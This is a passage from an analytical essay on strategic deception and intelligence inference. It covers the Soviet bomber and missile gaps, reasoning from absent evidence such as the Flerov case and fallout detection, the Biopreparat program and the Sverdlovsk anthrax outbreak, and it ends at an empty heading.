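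In the example, a quarrel over fishing with a stake of 1 occurs in 95% of years, and a crisis over the islands with a stake of 100 occurs in the other 5%. If Arvia lies only about the islands, the numerator is 2 × 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 9.05 and the denominator is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.088, so the diplomat is worth about 103. If Arvia lies every year, p is 1 and the average stake is 5.95, so the diplomat is worth 11.9 ÷ 0.81, or about 15. Waiting to lie until the islands are at stake is therefore worth about seven times as much as lying every year. Waiting remains better as long as the stake in the islands is more than about 13 times the stake in fishing.

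The same formula fits Axelrod's dice game, in which the player can take twice the number rolled, in dollars, and stop, or pay the number rolled and try again. The best policy is to wait for a three or higher, which is worth $8.25 on average, compared with $7 for taking the first roll. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) suggest a die with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to represent international affairs, where the most important events matter far more than typical ones. With that die, the best policy in Axelrod's game is to wait for one of the two highest faces.

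Belland's analysts see only the diplomat's record. Arvia will tell the truth about fishing every year whether it would never lie or plans to lie only about the islands. Twenty truthful years are equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analysts can't use the record to tell which is true. The record does rule out the possibility that Arvia lies whenever it can. If a crisis occurs in 5% of years, there is a 36% chance that twenty years will pass without one, so a long clean record is not unusual.

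This is why the accurate Soviet announcements of exercises before 1968 were such poor evidence about an invasion. Davis and Grabo had the same worry about Soviet deception in general. They thought potential enemies were probably saving their best methods for when national survival was at stake, so American analysts had seen few or none of them. Axelrod also concludes that leaders are likely to be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. Better surveillance may make this worse, because the more ordinary behavior leaders observe, the more confident they become that the opponent is predictable.

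The model does not imply that every honest government is saving a deception for later, and a government that is saving one should sometimes use it early. In Axelrod and Iliev's version, a resource that is likely to become useless soon should be used at once, even for a small gain. They apply this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so its makers had reason to hurry. The case fits the model but is a weak test of it, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what had happened when they estimated how long the worm would have stayed usable. Axelrod also notes that a resource should be used earlier in peacetime, when important events are rare, because it may be lost before the next important event.

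Belland can respond by giving more weight to what Arvia did the last time the stakes were high, as American analysts could have done with Vajpayee's order to test in 1996. Axelrod argues that a government should still trust some things however high the stakes are, because it has to rely on something. He suggests that treaties can sometimes reduce the problem. If two armies withdraw in many small steps of about equal importance, neither side has much more to gain from cheating at one step than at the step before.

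## Exaggerating strength: the bomber gap and the missile gap

Most of the deceptions in earlier sections hid something real, but a government can also create signs of a capability it lacks. It may do this to deter an attack, as Saddam Hussein apparently did by staying ambiguous about his weapons, to gain bargaining power, or to impress allies and its own public. Like most deceptions, faking strength requires secrecy.

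The Soviet Union of the 1950s was secretive enough to exaggerate its strength and be believed. Americans came to fear that it would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States, and later that it would have far more missiles, but neither the "bomber gap" nor the "missile gap" existed.

### From ten bombers to 247

At the May Day parade of 1954, the Soviet air force showed a single new jet bomber, which Western analysts called the Bison. A year later, American observers watched rehearsals for the next parade and saw as many as ten at once. According to the National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), the US Air Force inferred that at least 17 existed and that production had begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than expected. It calculated that the Soviet Union would build 55 by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957. The previous estimate had been 50 in service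 by the middle of 1957.

At an air show in Moscow on 13 July 1955, observers counted 28 Bison bombers in groups of ten, nine and nine. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. The Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. To project production, it worked out the factory's floor space from German wartime photographs and assumed two shifts of workers, rising efficiency and, later, a second factory. In 1956 the American intelligence agencies jointly predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 bombers within four or five years. American planners had calculated that it would need about 500 to attack the United States, and Kaplan thinks this made analysts too ready to accept evidence that fitted that number.

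CIA economists found the error by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. But the aircraft also carried marks showing when the factory had made them, and there was too little time between batches for it to have built the missing aircraft.

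The first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, in July 1956, photographed nine bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, according to *Metz, France*. The Air Force had claimed that almost 100 existed. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the real force never exceeded 150 plus about 50 tankers.

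### Did the same bombers fly past twice?

In a popular story, the Soviet air force fooled the observers in July 1955 by flying the same aircraft past more than once. In the Arms Control Wonk (2012) version, the same ten bombers passed six times. Kaplan reports only that some analysts speculated years later that the aircraft had gone around twice, and adds that the theory "has never been confirmed."

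Groups of ten, nine and nine could have been one formation that passed three times and lost an aircraft after the first pass, or 28 different aircraft. The CIA's economists suggested that the Soviet Union might have flown every Bison it had. The story of repeated passes is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

Even if the story is true, the trick explains little of the error, because counting ten aircraft as 28 would multiply the number by only 2.8. In April, before the air show, the Air Force had already gone from ten aircraft to a forecast of 247. American overestimates of Soviet airpower were also older than the Bison. *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* (Verrier, 2023) dates them to the early 1940s.

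### Sputnik and the boasts

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and announced the test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers close to the truth. They now changed the date to 1958 or 1959, and in December 1957 they forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number.

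Soviet leaders encouraged this belief. In February 1959 Khrushchev declared that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. According to an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in the same collection, a CIA paper accepted the claim as fact in June. But the first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon because it needed huge support facilities and a supercold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet Union therefore deployed only a handful while it developed a better one.

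An early reason to doubt the forecast was that by August 1958 American radar had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the count must be wrong. He argued that in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests, so a country about to deploy 100 missiles must have done more than six. Over the following months Dulles and his staff accepted this reasoning but concluded that the count was right and the forecast was wrong.

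The table shows what the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961. The figures come from Garthoff, from Parkinson and Potter, and from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), except for the last estimate, which comes from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The 1957 forecast is for missiles, and the later ones are for launchers.

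| Date of estimate | CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | Up to 500 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the CIA's range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| **Real number** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

In August 1960 the agencies had very little evidence for any of these figures. They admitted in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify a single operational launch site. They based the figures partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want.

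### The gap in American politics

Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president in 1960, took up Lanphier's claims. He and most other Democrats in Congress heard only the Air Force's figures. They did not know about the U-2, so when officials denied there was a gap, the senators thought them foolish or dishonest. President Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him skeptical of the missile gap, but he could not publicly explain why without revealing the U-2. Senator John Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his successful campaign for president.

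Experts outside government had the same problem. Analysts at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against figures of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought were cautiously low. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected only 50.

### How satellites closed the gap

U-2 flights had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to settle the question, and they ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. In August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who later helped the CIA during the Cuban crisis, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. His report alone did not persuade the agencies, which in June still estimated 50 to 100 launchers.

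By September 1961 the photographs gave good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. A rough calculation shows why this was enough to rule out a large force. Suppose that each base held eight launchers and had an even chance of lying in the unseen half. The chance that three bases, with 24 launchers, would all go unseen is one in eight. For 25 bases, with 200 launchers, it is about one in 34 million. The agencies could therefore use the photographs to rule out a force of 200 launchers, but not one of 25, the top of the new estimate. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

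### Who was responsible

Bird and Bird attribute the missile gap to Soviet secrecy, deceptive announcements, limited American intelligence collection, biased analysis and the real success of Soviet tests, but don't say how much each contributed. Garthoff mainly blames the lack of information and a preference for worst-case assumptions. Analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only waste some money.

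The estimates of August 1960 suggest roughly how much of the error Soviet boasts could explain. Every agency had heard the same boasts, yet the Army and Navy came within 46 launchers of the correct number, while the Air Force was too high by 196. The boasts cannot easily explain the additional 150, about three-quarters of the Air Force's error, unless its analysts were much more gullible than the Army's. The same reasoning applies to about two-thirds of the CIA's error.

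Institutional interests probably explain part of the spread in the estimates. A large Soviet missile force justified a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their lower figures were not disinterested either, and the Navy had underestimated Soviet nuclear programs for years. But the CIA had no missiles to pay for and still estimated 150, so worst-case assumptions must have mattered too.

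Electoral interests affected public opinion more than they did the estimates. Parkinson and Potter write that a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960 influenced later estimates, but the CIA's figure for mid-1961 hardly changed between February and August.

Soviet deception therefore seems to have been a smaller cause than American assumptions or Soviet secrecy. Without that secrecy, the boasts would have failed at once. Deception still mattered, because the claim of mass production gave analysts a reason to keep expecting missiles they could not find. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and missiles, did suspect deception, but they wrongly argued that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barns and monasteries.

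### What the bluff cost the Soviet Union

The bluff brought the Soviet Union little even while Americans believed it. In late 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin, but they refused and he let the deadline pass. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed to build so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

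Exposure of the exaggeration made the Soviet position worse. On 21 October 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The Soviet Union could no longer make up for its lack of missiles by overstating how many it had.

Historians disagree about how far the exposure of the bluff led to the deployment in Cuba the next year. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued in 1966 that Khrushchev wanted to replace the lost bluff quickly and cheaply with shorter-range missiles, which the Soviet Union already had in large numbers. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, also give weight to his fear that the United States would invade the island. The two motives are compatible, and Khrushchev mentioned both in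 his memoirs. The timing fits Horelick and Rush's argument, but the Soviet Union would have been behind in missiles even if Khrushchev had never boasted, so the exposure may only have made an existing problem more urgent.

After Khrushchev fell in 1964, his successors built the large force he had pretended to have. The Soviet Union reached 1,450 ICBM launchers in 1971, according to Garthoff, five years later than the Air Force had predicted. This time American analysts' estimates were too low, which CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes to their failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

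### Cheap and costly signals

Economists and political scientists call a sign a costly signal if a pretender would lose more by producing it than they would gain from the deception. Suppose Arvia has ten landing craft and would gain 10 units if Belland believed it had fifty.

| Sign | Cost if Arvia has fifty craft | Cost if it has ten |
|---|---|---|
| A speech claiming fifty | 0 | 0 |
| Fifty craft pass a distant observer, one group at a time | 1 | 1 (the same ten pass five times) |
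| Fifty loaded craft land together in plain view | 3 | 43 (Arvia must buy forty more) |

Arvia would make the speech or hold the parade whether it had ten craft or fifty, so Belland can't use either to work out which number is true. It can use only the landing, because Arvia would spend 3 units on it if it had fifty craft but would not spend 43 if it had ten. If Arvia spent the 43 anyway, it would then own fifty craft, and Belland would still be right to infer fifty from the landing.

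Arvia has some reason not to lie if it expects to suffer for it later. If it would lose 20 units by being exposed, the false speech is worth making only while the chance of exposure is below one in three. Better surveillance therefore makes boasts somewhat more credible, provided that the speaker knows about the surveillance and cares about being caught.

Khrushchev's claim of mass production was unverified, like an AI company's claim about a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The air show proved that the Soviet Union had at least ten Bison bombers. Nobody could have faked Sputnik, but it proved only that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, and Americans assumed the other 499 existed. A large missile force would have required construction on a scale that was hard to fake. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that building the 500-missile force would take up to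 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen construction on that scale.

The tail numbers do not fit this test, because the Soviet Union could easily have painted false ones. They were good evidence only because the Soviets apparently did not know that the CIA was reading them. The CIA also learned much from the radio signals that Soviet missiles sent back during tests, but the National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) notes that most countries now apparently encrypt such signals.

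## Inferring a secret program from missing evidence and indirect traces

Satellite photographs could disprove the missile gap because they covered so much of the ground where missiles were likely to be. But people looking for a hidden laboratory usually cannot say how thorough their search was, so finding nothing may only mean that it was well hidden. Analysts therefore also watch for ordinary activity that stops without explanation, and for side effects of secret work, such as escaped gas or odd purchases.

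### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose Belland thinks there is a 30% chance that Arvia has a secret weapons program, and a search would have a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. The search finds nothing. Call the first figure *p* and the second *d*. Either the program exists and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no program, which has probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pd*, so:

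*probability of a program after an empty search = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)*

In the example this is 0.12 ÷ 0.82, or about 15%. The result depends heavily on *d*:

| Chance that the search would find a real program (*d*) | Probability of a program after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

The value of *d* should be the chance of finding a program whose owner is hiding it from this particular search. Analysts can easily set it too high, because most of the programs they know about are ones that somebody found. If Belland uses 60% when the true figure is 10%, it will report a 15% chance that a program exists instead of 28%.

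In mid-September 1962, U-2s were not flying over the interior of Cuba, so *d* was zero there. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), by the historian David Holloway, describes a similar case in which the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before the first test in August 1953. Americans assumed that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb as hard as it could, and they were right not to be reassured by the lack of reports.

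Repeating a search helps less than one might expect. Suppose Belland considers it equally likely that Arvia hides things well (*d* = 10%) or badly (*d* = 90%). If Belland treated three searches as independent, each with the average 50% chance of finding a program, three failures would lower the probability that one exists to 5%. But a well-hidden program would escape all three searches 73% of the time, and a badly hidden one almost never would, so the correct probability is 14%. Belland would learn more from a search method that Arvia had not prepared for.

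Belland can also measure *d* instead of guessing it by having some of its own engineers hide a mock program and asking a separate team to find it. It should not treat an empty search as proof of concealment, because finding nothing can never raise the probability above *p* unless someone has planted false signs.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

An absence is more informative when something that used to happen regularly has stopped. The best-known example is that of Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb, tells the story in The New York Review of Books (1995), drawing on Holloway's history of the Soviet project. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear research in 1941, and Flerov could not persuade colleagues or officials to restart it. He then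 noticed that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one.

The papers had stopped because physicists had decided to withhold them. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart traces the idea to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who feared from the mid-1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", but by March he had reluctantly agreed to delay a paper showing that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

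Szilard's friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris to ask it to wait as well. Joliot refused. His team had already published its first result, doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, and believed from a mistaken news release that the Americans had already announced the same discovery. In April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). That paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to approach their governments, and both countries soon had official research programs.

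Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American journals kept printing such papers. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists about the first step in making plutonium, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Earlier that month Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had started asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. It let harmless papers through and held back the rest, without any government involvement.

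Physicists had begun to hold back important results before the committee existed. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German physicists measured the same quantity wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

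Secrecy may have kept German physicists from trying a carbon reactor, but the lack of fission papers in journals led Flerov to suspect that the Americans were trying to build something. Secrecy was probably still the better choice, since the details would have helped a rival far more than knowing that a project existed. The committee might have made the gap less obvious by ensuring that dull fission papers still appeared regularly.

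Another version of the story relies on a narrower clue. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, repeats a remark by Igor Golovin, who worked in the Soviet project, that the Soviets were convinced partly by "the complete lack of any American response" to the 1940 discovery by Flerov and his colleague. Many papers get no response, so this is weaker evidence than the silence of a whole field, which is very unusual.

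### What the letter changed in Moscow

By the time Flerov wrote, Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the British government's MAUD report reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. The report concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Moscow did nothing at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the spies' information was too good and might be a trap.

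Stalin signed an order to study a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, five months after Flerov's letter. Peierls doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference. The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* states that Beria first told Stalin about the British and American plans in early 1942, probably before the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also credit secret reports with drawing the Kremlin's attention to its nuclear physicists.

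Russians have argued bitterly over whether scientists or spies deserve the credit for the Soviet bomb, so a source's affiliation matters. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian nuclear weapons center in Sarov and might be expected to favor the scientists, calls the role of intelligence "paramount" for 1941 to 1945. However, according to an editor's summary of a wartime letter to Beria from Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, both his own scientists and the intelligence reports pushed Stalin to start it. Flerov's letter may have been part of that pressure but was probably not decisive.

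Flerov's evidence had an advantage over the stolen MAUD report because it came from journals, which reached Moscow separately from the spies Beria distrusted. It would also have been very hard to fake, since the United States would have had to stop many of its best physicists from publishing for years. A Soviet official who worried that the report was a plant could have used the missing papers to check it.

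Neither kind of evidence made Stalin hurry. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory, and the crash program began after Hiroshima. Chernyshev argues that starting it sooner would hardly have helped, because the Soviet Union had no uranium.

### Gases, purchases, people and buildings

Secret work also has physical side effects, which can reveal more than silence does.

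| Trace | What it can reveal | Innocent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive gases and particles | That a reactor, a plutonium plant or a bomb has operated, and sometimes when | Power reactors, plants that make medical isotopes |
| Purchases | Which process the builder has chosen, and a limit on its scale | Ordinary industry |
| Movements of specialists | Which skills the work needs, and where it is | War service, better jobs |
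| Unexplained construction and power lines | The location and size of the work | Factories, military bases |

Reactors produce xenon-133, a radioactive gas with a half-life of about five days, so anyone who detects it knows that a reactor ran recently. In 1944 American aircraft flew over Germany with equipment to collect xenon and found no xenon-133. Germany had no working reactor, so the result was correct, but the flights could not have ruled out a reactor that was still under construction.

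Purchases can reveal a program before it produces anything. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told American intelligence that the works was making about 500 kilograms of calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Chemists can use calcium to turn uranium compounds into metal, and few other industries need so much of it. Two calcium atoms, with a combined mass of 80, free one uranium atom with a mass of 238, so 500 kilograms of calcium a day could yield at most about 1.5 tons of uranium a day.

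A specialist's field suggests what a new employer needs. Nikolaus Riehl, who had produced uranium metal for the German nuclear project, went to the Soviet Union at the end of the war and became a key figure at a plant that made it for Soviet reactors. By 1951, according to Holloway's interview, the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them in Eastern Europe, where most mined uranium. Nobody could hide mining on that scale. But mines show only that a government wants uranium, and American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb still differed widely in the late 1940s.

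The main weakness of these traces is that they can also come from the innocent sources in the table. The problem is worse when a government puts weapons work inside civilian institutions. Several traces together are much stronger evidence than one if no single innocent explanation covers them all. A new fertilizer plant could explain the construction and power lines at a site, but not the arrival of uranium metallurgists.

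### How filter paper exposed the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan and said nothing about it. At the urging of Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, the United States had set up a system to detect such a test from far away. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska brought back a filter paper that was more radioactive than usual.

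This alone meant little. The system had already given 111 alerts, and all of them had natural causes. Analysts then worked through the other explanations one at a time:

1. The natural radioactivity that collects on a filter mostly fades within a day or two. This material did not, and more flights picked up more of it.
2. Chemists separated the material into its elements and found radioactive forms of barium, molybdenum and cerium. These appear together when uranium or plutonium nuclei split, so the source was either a reactor or a bomb.
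3. The proportions of these substances gave the date. Molybdenum-99 decays faster than barium-140, and the ratio between them halves about every three and a half days. If the ratio has fallen to an eighth of its starting value, the two formed about ten and a half days earlier. A bomb makes everything at once, so every pair of substances gives the same date. A reactor that has run for months gives conflicting dates, because it has been building up the slow-decaying ones all that time. The samples agreed on the last days of August.
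4. Meteorologists traced the winds backward and found that the cloud had come from Soviet Asia.

The Naval Research Laboratory independently reached the same conclusion using rainwater. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, and Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret without the detection system.

The 111 earlier alerts did not create a cry-wolf problem because checking an alert took only another flight and some laboratory work, far less trouble than mobilizing an army. For an atmospheric test, *d* was high, but the method could detect only an explosion, not the years of design work before it. The Soviet Union had started its first reactor in December 1946 and a larger one for making plutonium in June 1948, so it already had a working bomb by the time the filter paper provided a warning.

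### Estimating rockets from decoys

Supply records can show how important a secret project is even when they don't describe what it does. During the Second World War, R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry, was trying to learn about the V-2, a long-range German rocket. Weapons and Warfare, citing Jones's memoir, describes a decoded German message that allocated petrol to research stations in order of priority. Peenemünde, where the Germans were developing the rocket, came second, far ahead of stations that the British already knew to be important.

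The Germans also built decoy sites for the V-2. Jones used the numbering of these sites to estimate that the Germans were planning for about 800 rockets a month. They had intended 900, so the estimate was only 11% too low.

Numbers on decoys can reveal how many real sites there are. In an invented example, Arvia numbers all its launch sites, real and dummy, in one series, and Belland finds four dummies numbered 7, 15, 26 and 32. If these four are a random sample, the highest number is probably below the total by about the average gap between the numbers found. To get the standard estimate of the total, Belland divides the highest number by the sample size, adds the result to the highest number and subtracts one, which gives 32 + 8 − 1 = 39 sites. If Belland also knows that a third of the sites are dummies, it can estimate that about 26 are real.

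Deceivers are vulnerable to this method because decoys need planning too. Someone has to decide how many to build and tell the crews which is which, and a set of decoys looks wrong if it is far larger or smaller than the force it imitates. The method fails once the adversary suspects it. Arvia could skip numbers as easily as the Soviet Union could have repainted its bombers' tails, and Jones's good result is only one case.

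### Testing for an innocent explanation

A British physicist who looked for Soviet papers on fission in 1942 and found none might have inferred a secret program, as Flerov did, and would have been wrong. Soviet nuclear research had stopped because most of the physicists were doing other war work. Holloway writes that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, but didn't publish their paper because Germany invaded.

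A watcher should first check whether a gap in publications could be due to chance. If a subject normally produces two papers a month at random intervals, the chance of seeing none for six months is about 1 in 160,000. If it normally produces one paper every two months, the chance is 5%, and the gap deserves little attention. This test can detect a change but can't explain it.

Timing can help to identify why papers are missing. The absence of fission papers that Flerov noticed had another obvious explanation, since by April 1942 the United States was also at war and many of its physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. But Breit's committee had begun holding back papers in June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. A reader who checked when fission papers became scarce could have largely ruled out the war as the reason.

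When publication stops on one subject, it also helps to check whether it continues on related ones. Suppose Arvia's engineers stop publishing on rocket fuel. If a secrecy order is the reason, the chance that they still publish on related subjects might be 80%. If the army has drafted them, or their journal has run out of money, the chance might be only 10%. Finding papers on those subjects would then favor secrecy over these other explanations by a likelihood ratio of 8. Analysts can make the same comparison when AI researchers stop publishing on a subject, although companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

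Finally, the watcher can look for other signs that should be visible if the suspicion is right. Engineers on a secret project have to live somewhere, and their laboratory has to buy equipment. It supports the suspicion if several of them have moved to the same small town, but if they turn up at universities abroad or in ordinary factories, the silence probably has an innocent cause.

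## Hiding weapons work inside civilian institutions

A government can hide weapons work inside a civilian institution that would employ the same kinds of specialists anyway. This avoids the questions raised when engineers disappear into a small town. For example, Arvia could develop biological weapons in an institute that really does make vaccines. Belland could then photograph the buildings, read the staff list and follow the deliveries without learning that anything is wrong.

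Weapons work inside a civilian institution can stay hidden even from an inspector who enters the building, whereas a camouflaged tank is exposed once someone lifts the net. In a vaccine institute, the inspector sees only dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, as War on the Rocks points out, "may produce beer, vaccines, or biological agents," and a computing center can serve similarly varied users.

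Analysts therefore have to separate indicators of existence, which show that a facility is there and what it could do, from indicators of purpose, which show what its owner uses it for. Nearly all biological weapons plants have fermenters, but so do nearly all vaccine plants, so seeing fermenters has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and does little to distinguish the two. If, for example, 60% of weapons plants but only 1% of honest plants buy far more supplies than their declared work needs, such purchases have a likelihood ratio of 60. Arvia has to hide only the indicators of purpose, because honest plants show the same indicators of existence.

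### Biopreparat

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In April 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that American and Soviet negotiators had dropped two British proposals from the treaty, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own program, which dated from 1928.

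The Soviet military did its biological weapons work at its own sites until 1973 and 1974, when the leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization for biotechnology and medicines. According to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, its main purpose was to hide weapons work. Davis counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. Some of the 52 were only workshops or garages. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 facilities for the whole program, including those of three ministries, but counts only places that did research, development or production.

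Even a 15% share of civilian work was enough to give each site a truthful cover story. Biopreparat recruited the kind of scientists who elsewhere joined drug companies and universities, so its hiring looked normal. At least seven or eight of the program's plants were meant to start making weapons only when ordered to before a major war, so there was little illegal production to detect in peacetime.

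Western governments were also not looking very hard. Davis writes that they closed intelligence desks after 1972 and focused almost entirely on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, wrongly doubted that the United States had given up its program. American deception might have encouraged this doubt, since until mid-1971 a double agent was falsely telling Soviet intelligence that the program continued in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the lie had not influenced their government's decision, though the available Soviet documents never mention it.

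### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax, mainly a disease of livestock, killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. After reports reached the Western press the next year, Soviet journals said the victims had caught it from infected animals and their meat. American agencies suspected that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city that was not part of Biopreparat.

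The meat story was believable because parts of it were true. Anthrax had occurred in the region's animals since before 1917, and livestock had died of it south of the city that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States, describing 79 patients with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form. Several of the scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

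Meselson got permission to investigate in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how his team worked without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They pieced together details of 77 patients from a government list of the dead, gravestones, surviving hospital lists, interviews with survivors and victims' families, and notes on 42 autopsies that Russian pathologists had performed during the epidemic. The autopsies showed that the dead had inhaled the bacteria.

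The team knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of the patients were placed in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended daytime classes for army reservists at a base in the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first recorded illness came on 4 April. Between those dates, according to the airport's weather records, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. Animals had also died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 km away.

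Bad meat is very unlikely to have caused cases along the wind's path for 50 km, though it could have produced a cluster around one market. In Abramovo, a village where seven sheep and a cow died, the owners remembered no human cases. If meat had been the source, infected animals should also have died well before the people who ate them, but the first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill. A sheep reportedly slaughtered on 28 March may be an exception, but the team found no diagnosis for it.

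The study settled where the anthrax came from, but Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what the compound had been working on. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine, which would also have been a reason to keep anthrax. The outbreak was therefore excellent evidence that the compound had anthrax, but much weaker evidence of what the anthrax was for. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause." The chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee later expressed doubt about this.

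### A defector and the inspections

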